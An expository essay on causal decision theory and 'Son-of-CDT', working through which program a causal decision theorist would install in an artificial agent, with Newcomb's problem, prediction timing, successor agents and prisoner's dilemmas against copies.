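# What a causal decision theorist would program into an artificial agent

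## Causal decision theory and the choice of a program

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, a rational agent maximises expected utility, which means it multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by a probability, adds up the products, and picks the act with the highest total. The versions differ over which probability to use. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that a rational agent picks the act with the best expected causal consequences. According to Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online primer, CDT is the most commonly accepted version in contemporary philosophy.

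Philosophers developed CDT for an agent facing a choice. The designer of an artificial agent instead chooses the rule that the agent will later follow. Writing a rule has effects, just as signing a contract does, so a designer who accepts CDT can use it to decide which rule would have the best effects if written. In some cases where other parties can foresee what the agent will do, that rule is not CDT. The standard case of such foresight is Newcomb's problem.

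### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The predictor has a good record, which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) puts at 99% correct. The agent knows all of this except what the forecast was.

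| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

To say what CDT recommends here, one needs an exact definition of causal expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* covers several, among them David Lewis's of 1981. Lewis started from what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a full account of what would and would not follow, causally, from the acts now open to the agent. The agent is unsure which hypothesis is true but cannot influence the matter, so the probabilities in the sum carry no condition on the act:

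$$EU(A)=\sum_i P(K_i)\,U(K_i \,\&\, A)$$

In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. Let *p* be the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that the box is full. Then, in dollars:

$$EU(\text{one-box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EU(\text{two-box}) = 1{,}001{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000 whatever *p* is, so an agent should take both boxes whether it feels sure that the million is there or sure that it is not. The predictor's accuracy can affect *p*, but not the $1,000 difference.

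The result depends on dividing up the possibilities correctly. If the possibilities were instead "the predictor was right" and "the predictor was wrong", with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, one-boxing would have an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. But the agent's act helps determine whether the predictor was right. If the box is full, taking it alone makes the prediction correct and taking both makes it false. Lewis's restriction to dependency hypotheses excludes this division.

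Yudkowsky and Soares use a second formulation, which relies on the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Such a graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. For Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the agent's predisposition to its act. Another runs from the predisposition to the prediction, and from there a further arrow leads to the contents of the box. The payoff depends on the act and the box. Pearl's *do* operator represents an intervention: it sets a node to a chosen value, cuts the arrows that lead into that node, and recalculates only what lies downstream. A CDT agent that has observed *x* picks the act

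$$\arg\max_{a}\; E\left[\,U \mid do(\text{Act}=a),\ \text{Obs}=x\,\right]$$

When the act is set to one-boxing in this way, it no longer depends on the predisposition. The prediction and the contents of the box don't change, so the agent again finds two-boxing better by $1,000.

### The evidential and logical alternatives

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational agent picks the act whose performance would be the best news. Its sum uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so the agent asks how likely the million is given that it one-boxes, and how likely given that it two-boxes. At 99% accuracy the answers are 0.99 and 0.01:

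$$E[U \mid \text{one-box}] = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$E[U \mid \text{two-box}] = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

The EDT agent one-boxes, and at these payoffs it would do so with any predictor more than 50.05% accurate.

Causal decision theorists object that an act can be good news without having good effects. Their usual example is an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and, separately, gives nearly all of them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so a simple EDT agent abstains, giving up the $1,000 without reducing its risk of cancer. A CDT agent smokes. Some defenders of EDT reply that an agent who can feel its own craving already has the evidence, so smoking adds no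 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this defence requires agents to know their own beliefs and desires, which not all agents do.

Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views, including functional and updateless decision theory, on which an agent chooses as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although no signal passes between them. Functional decision theory models a choice as an intervention on a node for the output of the agent's decision function, and both the act and the prediction are downstream of that node. One-boxing therefore scores $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, as under EDT. But the lesion does not depend on the output of any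 decision function, so the same agent smokes. The theory's proponents acknowledge that, although Pearl explained how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, nobody has yet done the same for logical dependence.

### Writing a rule as an act

People seldom meet exact copies of themselves or near-perfect predictors of their behaviour. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that AI systems are in a different position, because other agents can duplicate or inspect their source code or weights. An agent's code may therefore matter before the agent has acted.

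Installation is the moment at which a designer fixes an agent's decision rule, or at which an agent rewrites its own. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, follow the philosopher Brian Skyrms in treating the choice of a decision procedure as a decision problem in its own right. Let *R* be the set of programs that the installer could write, and suppose that the installer and the agent want the same things, so that no conflict of aims muddies the comparison. An installer who accepts CDT then solves

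$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r\in R}\; \sum_i P_0(K_i)\,U(K_i \,\&\, \text{install } r)$$

Here *P*₀ stands for the installer's credences at installation, and each *K* is a hypothesis about what depends causally on the installation. In the notation of graphs, the installer maximises *E*₀[*U* | *do*(Rule = *r*)]. This is Lewis's formula applied to the act of installing a rule, so the installer needs no new theory. If *r*\* were CDT in every case, CDT would be self-recommending, meaning that an agent following CDT would choose CDT if it could choose which theory to follow. The rule that CDT actually selects is called Son-of-CDT, after Arbital's *Son of CDT*.

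An agent running CDT solves a different problem when it reaches the boxes. Its program and everything the program has already caused are then in the past, so the agent holds them fixed when it compares acts. MacDermott and colleagues show the contrast in a single graph, in which the decision rule has its own node, with one arrow to the act and another to the mechanism behind the prediction. An intervention on the act cuts the first arrow and doesn't change the prediction, whereas an intervention on the rule leaves both arrows in place and can change the act and the prediction together.

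Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, builds a measure of performance on the same contrast. The measure is the expected utility that would result if someone set the agent's decision theory from outside. Sjölander has in mind a policy-maker who promotes a theory across a whole population, through education or regulation, but the arithmetic carries over to a designer with one machine. For Newcomb's problem the value of installing *r* is

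$$1{,}000 \times P(\text{agent two-boxes} \mid do(r)) \;+\; 1{,}000{,}000 \times P(\text{predictor foresaw one-boxing} \mid do(r))$$

The agent at the boxes can affect only the first term. Whether the installer can affect the second depends on where the predictor's knowledge of the agent comes from.

Sjölander also proves that if agents have correct models of their situation, and a decision theory affects utility only through the acts it leads to, then CDT does at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act to everybody. Under those conditions, a designer has no reason to look for a different rule that would, say, make every agent one-box. Newcomb's problem can break the second condition, because the rule may affect the prediction, and therefore the money, other than through the act.

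### Binding, and the choice of a policy

The installer's choice can settle what the agent does at the boxes because a program can bind the agent, fixing its later behaviour now so that it makes no further choice when the time comes. Ordinarily an agent cannot bind itself just by resolving to act a certain way. On a common view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, expected utility ranks only options that an agent can adopt at will and at once. A series of future choices is not such an option, since the agent can carry it out only by making each choice in turn, and an agent following CDT will judge each choice by its effects from then on. But if a designer writes "take one box" into a program and includes no step at which the agent reconsiders, the option the designer chooses today includes the agent's act tomorrow. An agent that can rewrite its own program can bind itself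 in the same way.

The closest a person can come to choosing a program is to cultivate a disposition. Causal decision theorists can accept, as the encyclopedia notes, that it is rational to prepare for Newcomb's problem by becoming the sort of person who one-boxes, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are on the table. The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts with different effects. CDT does not favour accepting every offer of binding, however. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a CDT agent that is offered, before any cancer has spread, the chance to bind itself never to smoke. It would decline because the binding would not improve its chances of survival.

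Not every agent can bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that if a decision rule leads to disaster only for agents that cannot, this does not count against the rule. Meacham rejects that claim in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), and the disagreement bears on whether Son-of-CDT counts for or against causal decision theory.

A program must also cover situations that may never arise. It specifies a policy, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, rather than a single act on a single occasion. This difference matters in a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing that box full. If the predictor instead had to forecast what the agent will actually do, an agent that one-boxed only on seeing the box empty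 would falsify every forecast, so no predictor of that agent could be reliable.

With two possible observations and two acts there are four policies. Suppose that the agent fixes its policy before the predictor studies it, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
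| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |

An agent that chooses acts ends up in the bottom row. It takes both boxes if it sees a full box, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000, and also if it sees an empty one, because $1,000 is more than nothing. EDT gives the same advice here, because an agent that can see the money learns nothing more about it from its own act. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a CDT or EDT agent that could bind itself beforehand would instead choose the second row, which raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010.

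Ranking policies instead of acts produces this change only if the ranking uses the credences the agent held before it looked. An agent that ranked policies after seeing the full box would still prefer a policy of two-boxing when the box is full, since it would already see the million. An installer meets this requirement automatically because they install the code before seeing either box.

Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent that chooses a policy can always copy one that responds to each observation as it comes, by choosing the policy that agent would follow, but the reverse does not hold. A complete policy does not settle which program to install, however. Two programs can match every observation to the same act and still differ in how long they run, how much heat they generate, or how easily a rival can read them. Those differences also have effects, so the installer maximises over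 programs, each of which determines a policy.

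## Newcomb's problem when the agent is examined before or after installation

An installer can influence a prediction only if the predictor's knowledge of the agent depends on what the installer writes. Arbital illustrates this condition with an agent that follows CDT and gains the ability to rewrite its own program at 7am. At 9am, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice and then sets out the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. It bases the forecast on a scan of the agent that it took at either 8am or 6am.

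The agent rewrites itself at 7am, so a scan at 8am captures the new program and a scan at 6am captures only the old one. A good enough predictor can still deduce from the old program that the agent will rewrite itself, what it will write, and what the new program will do when it faces the boxes. If the forecast is 99% accurate in either case, the two versions differ only in how the predictor came to know what the agent will do.

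### What the agent writes at 7am

If the scan takes place at 8am, the program that the agent installs affects its winnings in two ways. It determines the act at 9am, and it also determines what the scan picks up, and through the scan the forecast and the contents of the opaque box. An intervention on the program therefore changes the chance that the box is full:

$$P_0(\text{full} \mid do(\text{install one-boxing})) = 0.99$$

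$$P_0(\text{full} \mid do(\text{install two-boxing})) = 0.01$$

The expected values of the two programs follow:

$$EU(\text{install one-boxing}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{install two-boxing}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

An EDT agent does the same arithmetic when it faces the boxes. Here, though, the agent is choosing which program to write, and each probability describes an effect of that choice, so a CDT agent can accept the result without changing its theory. If it did nothing at 7am, it would still be running CDT at 9am and would take both boxes, so rewriting itself is worth $979,000 to it. Rewriting is still worthwhile with a much less accurate predictor. At 60% accuracy, the one-boxing program is worth $600,000 and the two-boxing program is worth $401,000.

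A CDT agent that could not rewrite itself would pay for a cruder way to bind itself. In Arbital's example, before the predictor arrives, the agent spends $100 or even $100,000 on an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the transparent box behind. If someone unexpectedly offers, at the boxes, to send the assistant away for $100, the agent pays again. It does so even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, because the $1,000 in the transparent box is worth more than the fee. Rewriting itself would avoid this problem, because no CDT agent would remain to accept the offer.

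Now suppose that the scan took place at 6am. The agent's state at 6am influenced both the forecast and what the agent is about to write, which is why the two match so well. But an intervention on the program cuts the arrow that leads into it from the earlier state, and no other path connects the program to the forecast. The chance *p* that the box is full is the same whatever the agent installs:

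$$EU(\text{install one-boxing}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

$$EU(\text{install two-boxing}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000$$

Installing two-boxing is better by $1,000. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an online essay on the logical approach, traces CDT's ordinary two-boxing to a similar cut between the act and the agent's source code. With a 6am scan, the agent makes the cut two hours earlier and one link further up the causal chain, but still after the scan.

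The value of *p* does not affect the choice, although the agent can estimate it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent that can follow its own reasoning should expect to take both boxes, and that the predictor can follow that reasoning too. At 7am the agent should therefore expect the predictor to foresee a two-boxing program, which puts *p* near 0.01. By the agent's estimate, installing one-boxing is then worth $10,000 and installing two-boxing $11,000. Even if it knows that agents who install one-boxing after a 6am scan average $990,000, it still concludes that doing the same would cost it $1,000.

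*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) illustrates the appeal of this reasoning with an example from Gary Drescher. The agent has a friend who can see inside the opaque box and, whatever is in it, will advise taking both boxes. The example also applies at 7am. A friend who had studied the 6am scan could work out the forecast before the agent started writing and, whatever the forecast, would recommend a program that two-boxes. Before an 8am scan, nobody could give such advice, because the forecast will depend on what the agent writes after hearing it.

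If an agent may face either kind of predictor and will be able to tell which, the best program by CDT's standard one-boxes after an 8am scan and two-boxes after a 6am scan.

### The rule in general form

Soares and Fallenstein state the general result. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at time *t* will install a program that from then on takes the act that would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at *t*. A causal counterfactual here is the model that results from an intervention on a causal graph. Let *t*₀ be the moment of installation, *E*₀ an expectation taken with the agent's credences at that moment, and π(*x*) the act that policy π prescribes for observation *x*. Son-of-CDT then acts as follows:

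$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\; E_0\left[\,U \mid do(\text{Policy}_{t_0}=\pi)\,\right]$$

$$\text{Act}(x)=\pi^{*}(x)$$

When CDT chooses at the boxes, it maximises *E*[*U* | *do*(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*], the expected utility of act *a* given the observation *x*. Son-of-CDT intervenes on the installation instead of the act, and it compares policies using the credences held at *t*₀, before updating on *x*.

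The formula has no separate term for predictors or scans, but it still distinguishes forecasts that depend on the policy from those that don't. If the probability of a forecast under *do*(Policy = π) varies with π, Son-of-CDT chooses as if its act could change the forecast. If the probability is the same for every π, the forecast drops out of the comparison, just as the box's contents do for an ordinary CDT agent. Arbital summarises the resulting cutoff as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am".

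A CDT agent would want to stop its later self from using the theory it uses now, even if its preferences never change. Soares and Fallenstein explain this with the notion of an optimization target, which is an agent's preferences together with its way of constructing counterfactuals. The agent wants money equally at 7am and 9am. At 7am, its counterfactuals allow the forecast from an 8am scan to vary with its choice, but by 9am they hold that forecast fixed. This would change its optimization target, so the 7am agent prevents the change by writing its current counterfactuals into its program. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, compares the change to a gradual loss of values, in which a CDT agent stops caring about each event as it passes out of the agent's future. Rewriting the program stops any further loss but does not restore what the agent has already lost.

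The drift gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself early. If it waited until 8.30am, the 8am scan would already have happened, and the agent would then program itself to two-box whenever the prediction was based on that scan. As calculated at 7am, the delay would reduce its expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000. An agent that expects scans at unpredictable times therefore has reason to rewrite itself at the first opportunity, before it knows which problems are coming.

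### Why the agent need not know what is coming

An agent rewriting itself at 7am does not need a list of the problems ahead. Arbital notes that Son-of-CDT needs no special instruction to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A program that relied on such an instruction would need a list. The instruction would give no guidance if the predictor offered three boxes instead of two, and it would also apply to forecasts from a 6am scan, where CDT gives no reason to one-box.

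The reason lies in how the expected utility of a policy breaks down. Suppose that the agent may meet various problems, and that at 7am it gives problem *j* the probability *w*ⱼ. Suppose too that the program will be able to tell which problem it faces, and that its response to one problem affects neither the chance of meeting any problem nor the payoffs in the others. Write πⱼ for the part of the policy that deals with problem *j*, and *U*ⱼ for the utility at stake there. Then:

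$$E_0\left[\,U \mid do(\pi)\,\right]=\sum_j w_j\,E_0\left[\,U_j \mid do(\pi_j)\,\right]$$

The agent can maximise each term separately, and the weight *w*ⱼ scales a term without changing which response is best. The program can therefore wait until a problem arrives before working out which response to it would have been best to install at 7am. It needs a causal model that includes the installation and a way to place the new problem in that model, but it does not need to have anticipated the problem. A problem to which the agent gave zero probability at 7am is harder to handle, because *P*₀ does not determine what to expect within it, and the installer must supply a convention for extending the model.

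An agent that cannot find out whether the predictor scanned it before or after installation must respond the same way in both cases. The better response then depends on how likely each case is.

A comment under Carlsmith's essay tells this story with two people in place of the program. Alice and Bob have complete faith in CDT. When they hear of Newcomb's problem, they agree that they should bind themselves to one-box if they get the chance, and they see no reason to wait. Since they are unlikely to meet that exact problem, they try to bind themselves for the whole class of problems it belongs to. After much mathematics they arrive at something that looks like logical decision theory, without ever doubting CDT. Another commenter, dxu, corrected the ending by pointing out that Alice and Bob would one-box only if the predictor based its prediction on them as they were after adopting the new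 theory. If the prediction came before their conversation, they would still two-box, even if the predictor could foresee how the conversation would end.

### Descent from the installation, not time on the clock

Arbital's entry on Son-of-CDT defines the cutoff by causal descent, although phrases such as "after 7am" suggest a time. The agent acts as if it controlled only those things that are both logically correlated with its choice and causally downstream of its creation. Everything that descends from the installation comes after it, but many later events do not descend from it, or do so only in ways that make no difference to the choice. In the 6am version, the predictor makes its forecast at 9am, two hours after the rewriting, but the agent does not act as if it controlled the forecast, because all the information in it comes from 6am.

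A predictor can forecast an agent's choice without examining the agent. Suppose a designer who follows CDT writes a program on Tuesday, and a predictor studied her on Monday. If the predictor understands how she reasons, it can forecast what she will write and how the program will choose. According to Arbital's entry, Son-of-CDT one-boxes if the predictor examined Son-of-CDT itself, and two-boxes if the predictor examined the CDT agent that wrote it and inferred the rest. The designer cannot change on Tuesday what the predictor learned on Monday, so she writes a program that two-boxes to collect the extra $1,000.

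Distance can have the same effect as an early scan. Imagine a station three light-hours away that holds a copy of the 6am scan and uses it at 9am to decide whether to credit the agent's account with $1,000,000. Nothing that happens to the agent at 7am can reach the station before 10am, so the 7am installation cannot affect the station's decision, even though the decision is later by the clock.

Better foresight does not lead Son-of-CDT to one-box against a predictor that examined the agent before installation. Suppose two predictors have equally accurate pictures of the new program, but one read it at 8am and the other deduced it from the old program. Son-of-CDT one-boxes against the first, expecting $990,000, and two-boxes against the second, expecting about $11,000. Arbital stresses that the agent does not make this distinction because it doubts the early predictor, which expects to meet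 the same 9am program either way.

For the agent to install one-boxing, it may not be enough that the installation affects the forecast. The forecast must vary with the content of the program. Suppose that the predictor works from the 6am scan but waits for a signal confirming that the rewriting has taken place, and that the signal is the same whatever the agent writes. The installation is then one of the forecast's causes, but no choice among new programs would alter the forecast, so the formula gives the same *p* for all of them and the agent installs two-boxing.

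To apply the cutoff, Son-of-CDT must estimate where a predictor's information came from as well as how accurate the predictor is. Soares and Fallenstein point out a large class of potential predictors whose information predates the cutoff. Anyone who has the agent's original source code can place the agent in a Newcomb-like problem that began in its causal past, however long ago the agent rewrote itself. If the predictor uses that code to run a simulation, the agent may have a further reason to one-box, because it may be unsure whether it is the original or the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines causal reasoning by an agent with this uncertainty.

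How often such cases would arise is disputed. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recasts logical decision theory as a general commitment to act as one would have wanted to bind oneself. A footnote argues that the cutoff causes practically no difficulty for humans, and probably almost all other agents, because nobody was predicting them in enough detail to matter before they made the commitment. This is plausible for people but less so for software, since its developers may keep exact copies of earlier versions. With the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win more on average than two-boxers even if the predictions are only slightly better than chance. The footnote's argument therefore requires that there be no useful early predictions, not just no perfect ones.

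### Why later generations keep the same cutoff

Son-of-CDT may in turn rewrite itself or build other agents. According to Arbital, every later generation keeps the original cutoff instead of getting a new one at each installation. This is because the formula has Son-of-CDT evaluate writing a successor, like any other act, by the counterfactuals of 7am.

Suppose that at noon the agent builds a successor that will meet the boxes at 2pm, and that the predictor works from a scan at 6am, 8am or 1pm. With the 6am or 8am scan the predictor has to deduce what the successor will be like, and with the 1pm scan it can examine the successor directly. Its accuracy is 99% throughout. The table gives the expected winnings from each kind of successor, reckoned from 7am:

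| Successor built at noon | Scan at 6am | Scan at 8am | Scan at 1pm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDT with no cutoff | $1,000,000*p* | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Cutoff at 7am | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Cutoff at noon | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| CDT, unable to rewrite itself | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

A successor with a cutoff at noon would two-box whenever the predictor relied on the 8am scan. But at 8am the agent was already running the program it had installed at 7am, and the predictor could deduce from that program what kind of successor the agent would build. The 7am installation therefore influences the forecast, and moving the cutoff to noon would lose $979,000. Removing the cutoff would lose $1,000 when the predictor relied on the 6am scan and gain nothing in the other cases. The successor with the 7am cutoff does at least as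 well as the others in every column, and it faces the same comparison when it builds its own successor.

An agent that had kept running CDT until noon would prefer a cutoff at noon to one at 7am. The 8am scan would by then lie in its past, so it would hold fixed any forecast based on that scan. If the predictor used the 8am scan, the agent would expect $1,000 more from the noon cutoff. The cutoff is set at the time a CDT agent first writes a decision rule, and it stays there because the resulting program no longer reasons as CDT does. In cases like these, Son-of-CDT is self-recommending, although CDT is not.

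The same holds when a designer writes the first program. If she installs Son-of-CDT on Tuesday and the agent rewrites itself on Friday, the cutoff remains Tuesday. Every later version still treats a predictor's examination of the agent on Wednesday as coming after the cutoff.

### Whether CDT has a reason to write the exception

Some participants in online discussions of Son-of-CDT object to the whole derivation. They argue that a CDT agent at 7am is choosing between two programs, not between one box and two. The simpler program always one-boxes, while the longer one one-boxes except when the predictor's information dates from before 7am. A predictor that examines the agent at 6:59 knows that the agent will rewrite itself a minute later and one-box from then on, so it will fill the box. On this view, even a strict follower of CDT has no motive to add the exception.

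In the version with the early scan, the objectors are in effect assigning these values:

$$EU(\text{plain program}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{program with the clause}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

The probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 are correct as probabilities that the box is full, conditional on the agent having installed one program or the other. But CDT evaluates each installation by its effects. The numbers would measure those effects only if what the agent writes at 7am could influence the forecast, and the predictor stopped gathering information before 7am. Without that influence, the box is full with the same probability *p* under both programs, and the clause earns $1,000. An agent that used the objectors' numbers would be reasoning as EDT or LDT does, and would have one-boxed at 9am without any rewriting.

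The objection also depends on the assumption that a scan at 6.59 reveals an agent about to install plain one-boxing. If the agent follows CDT and can write the clause, the scan reveals that it is about to do so, and the predictor leaves the box empty. One cannot stipulate that the predictor foresees one-boxing and then use that stipulation to settle what the agent writes, because an accurate forecast has to follow from what the agent actually does.

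So far we have assumed that the installer can specify the new program's behaviour case by case. The objectors are right about agents for which this is not possible. If the only programs available are unmodified CDT and a plain one-boxer, and forecasts from late scans are likely enough, a CDT agent will install the plain one-boxer. The new program will then also one-box against early scans, which by CDT's standard costs $1,000 each time, but the CDT agent will accept that cost for the sake of the gains from late scans. A similar result follows if the clause for two-boxing against early scans is expensive to write or run. The clause is worth $1,000 multiplied by the chance of meeting a predictor that relies on an early scan, or $10 if the chance is one in a hundred. By CDT's standard, a designer who would have to spend more than that on tracing the origins of each predictor's information should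 leave the clause out.

It also matters when the agent can first rewrite itself. If it had been able to do so at 5am, it could have influenced the 6am scan, and it would have programmed itself to one-box against both scans. Its program has a clause for 6am scans only because its first chance to rewrite itself came an hour later.

### Whether a plain LDT successor would earn more

Another objection is based on the agent's goals. Suppose that a CDT agent wants as much money as possible and can hand control to a successor with the same goal, either Son-of-CDT or an LDT agent with no cutoff. The LDT agent one-boxes against every predictor, early or late, and predictors reward agents that one-box, so it will end up with more money. The CDT agent can bring about that outcome only by choosing LDT, so CDT should recommend LDT.

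For the choice of successor to bring about the extra money, the predictor must respond to that choice. One participant who raised the objection came to see this, and acknowledged an unstated assumption that starting up a successor would make the predictor revise its forecast and fill the box. Some predictors may do that. But a forecast that the predictor revises in response to the successor descends from the installation, and Son-of-CDT one-boxes against such forecasts as well. The expected winnings, as a CDT agent reckons them when it chooses, are these:

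| What the predictor does | LDT with no cutoff | Son-of-CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Revises its forecast after examining the successor | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Keeps to what it learned before the choice | $1,000,000*p* | $1,000,000*p* + $1,000 |

The LDT successor does not earn more than Son-of-CDT in either row. The assumption that would make one-boxing profitable for the LDT successor also makes Son-of-CDT one-box, and without that assumption the LDT successor loses $1,000 by one-boxing.

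The objection is correct that if a predictor scans many agents early and forecasts their successors with 99% accuracy, the agents that later choose plain LDT will leave with $990,000 on average and those that choose Son-of-CDT with $11,000. A CDT agent accepts these averages but denies that it would have received the higher one had it chosen LDT, for the same reason that it smokes in the lesion problem. Someone who thinks the averages should guide the choice is rejecting CDT as a standard for installers, and has not shown that CDT itself recommends LDT.

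Plain LDT could still be the better choice on causal grounds if somebody rewarded the program itself and not only what it does at the boxes. Suppose a bank inspects the agent's code at 8am and gives $5,000 to any agent whose program contains no exception for early predictors. The inspection happens after installation and its result depends on what was installed, so leaving out the exception causes the agent to receive the $5,000. An agent that expected to meet one such bank and one predictor with a 6am scan would install LDT without the exception, gaining $5,000 from the bank and giving up $1,000 at the boxes.

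## Prisoner's dilemmas against copies and against programs that can be read

The usual test of how a decision theory handles copies is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
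| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out, a player who defects gains 1 and costs the opponent 2. Let *x* be the probability that a player cooperates and *y* the probability that the opponent does. The player's expected payoff is then

$$EU = 1 - x + 2y$$

A player that cannot influence *y* does best by defecting, even though each player gets 2 if both cooperate and only 1 if both defect. Cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting only if it raises the opponent's probability of cooperating by more than one half.

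### Rewriting before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that follows CDT and may rewrite itself at *t* = 1. At *t* = 2 someone makes an exact copy of it. At *t* = 3 the original and the copy may each rewrite themselves, and at *t* = 4 they play one prisoner's dilemma against each other.

The copying will duplicate whatever the agent writes at *t* = 1, so intervening on the program changes *x* and *y* together, and the payoff becomes 1 + *x*. Installing cooperation is worth 2 and installing defection is worth 1, so a causal decision theorist installs cooperation.

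Suppose the agent misses this chance and is still running CDT at *t* = 3. There are now two machines, and rewriting one has no effect on the other. If *p* is the probability that the other copy will cooperate, then

$$EU(\text{install cooperation}) = 2p$$

$$EU(\text{leave CDT in place}) = 2p + 1$$

The agent declines to rewrite itself, its copy declines for the same reason, and each gets 1. The agent knows at both *t* = 1 and *t* = 3 that the copies will act alike whenever the rewriting takes place, but only rewriting at *t* = 1 would cause them to act alike. Critics count it against CDT that its advice changes between the two times when what the agent wants does not. An agent that installed cooperation at *t* = 1 will keep it at *t* = 3, because its cutoff stays at *t* = 1.

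Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that an outsider who can reprogram one of the copies after the copying, and who cares only about that copy's payoff, should make it defect. If the twin is going to cooperate, this raises the copy's payoff from 2 to 3. The outsider can change *x* without changing *y*, because the twin has no part in the outsider's decision. At *t* = 3, however, each copy makes the decision itself while its twin works through the same calculation.

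The comparison of 2 with 1 assumes that the program cannot detect which machine it is running on. If the copy will carry a label, an agent that cares only about the original can install a program that cooperates when it finds the label and defects otherwise. The original then gets 3 and the copy gets nothing. An agent that valued both payoffs equally would still want both to cooperate, for a total of 4 instead of 3.

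The copy need not be perfect. If copying errors mean that the copy does what the original does only 90% of the time, installing cooperation at *t* = 1 raises *y* from 0.1 to 0.9. Installing cooperation is then worth 1.8, and installing defection is worth 1.2. With these payoffs, the two are equal when the copy matches the original 75% of the time. At *t* = 3, a CDT agent would not install cooperation however closely the copy resembled the original.

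Arbital applies this to the agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. It will install a program that cooperates with clones made after 7am but defects against a clone made at 6am, even though the 6am clone also gains this power at 7am and writes an identical program. If each of these two then makes a copy at 8am, four agents will be running the same program word for word, but each will cooperate with only one of the other three, the one whose program comes from the same 7am rewrite.

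### Twins beyond the reach of any installation

Carlsmith describes a case in which someone copies a deterministic AI system, moves the two copies far apart, and shows them identical inputs. Each copy can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. Neither choice can influence the other, because even a signal travelling at the speed of light would arrive too late.

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) credits Steven Brams (1975) and David Lewis (1979) with noticing that a prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem. With Carlsmith's amounts, the payoffs exactly match those of Newcomb's problem, and cooperating corresponds to one-boxing.

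A CDT agent defects against its twin, which Carlsmith finds very hard to accept. If one twin writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the other's, and neither could make the boards differ if it tried. The twins can only choose alike, so in Carlsmith's view the agent is choosing between $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects.

Son-of-CDT cooperates with a distant twin if the agent rewrites itself before the copying and the journey. The rewrite then influences what both twins do, so CDT installs cooperation, even though the twins can no longer affect each other when they play.

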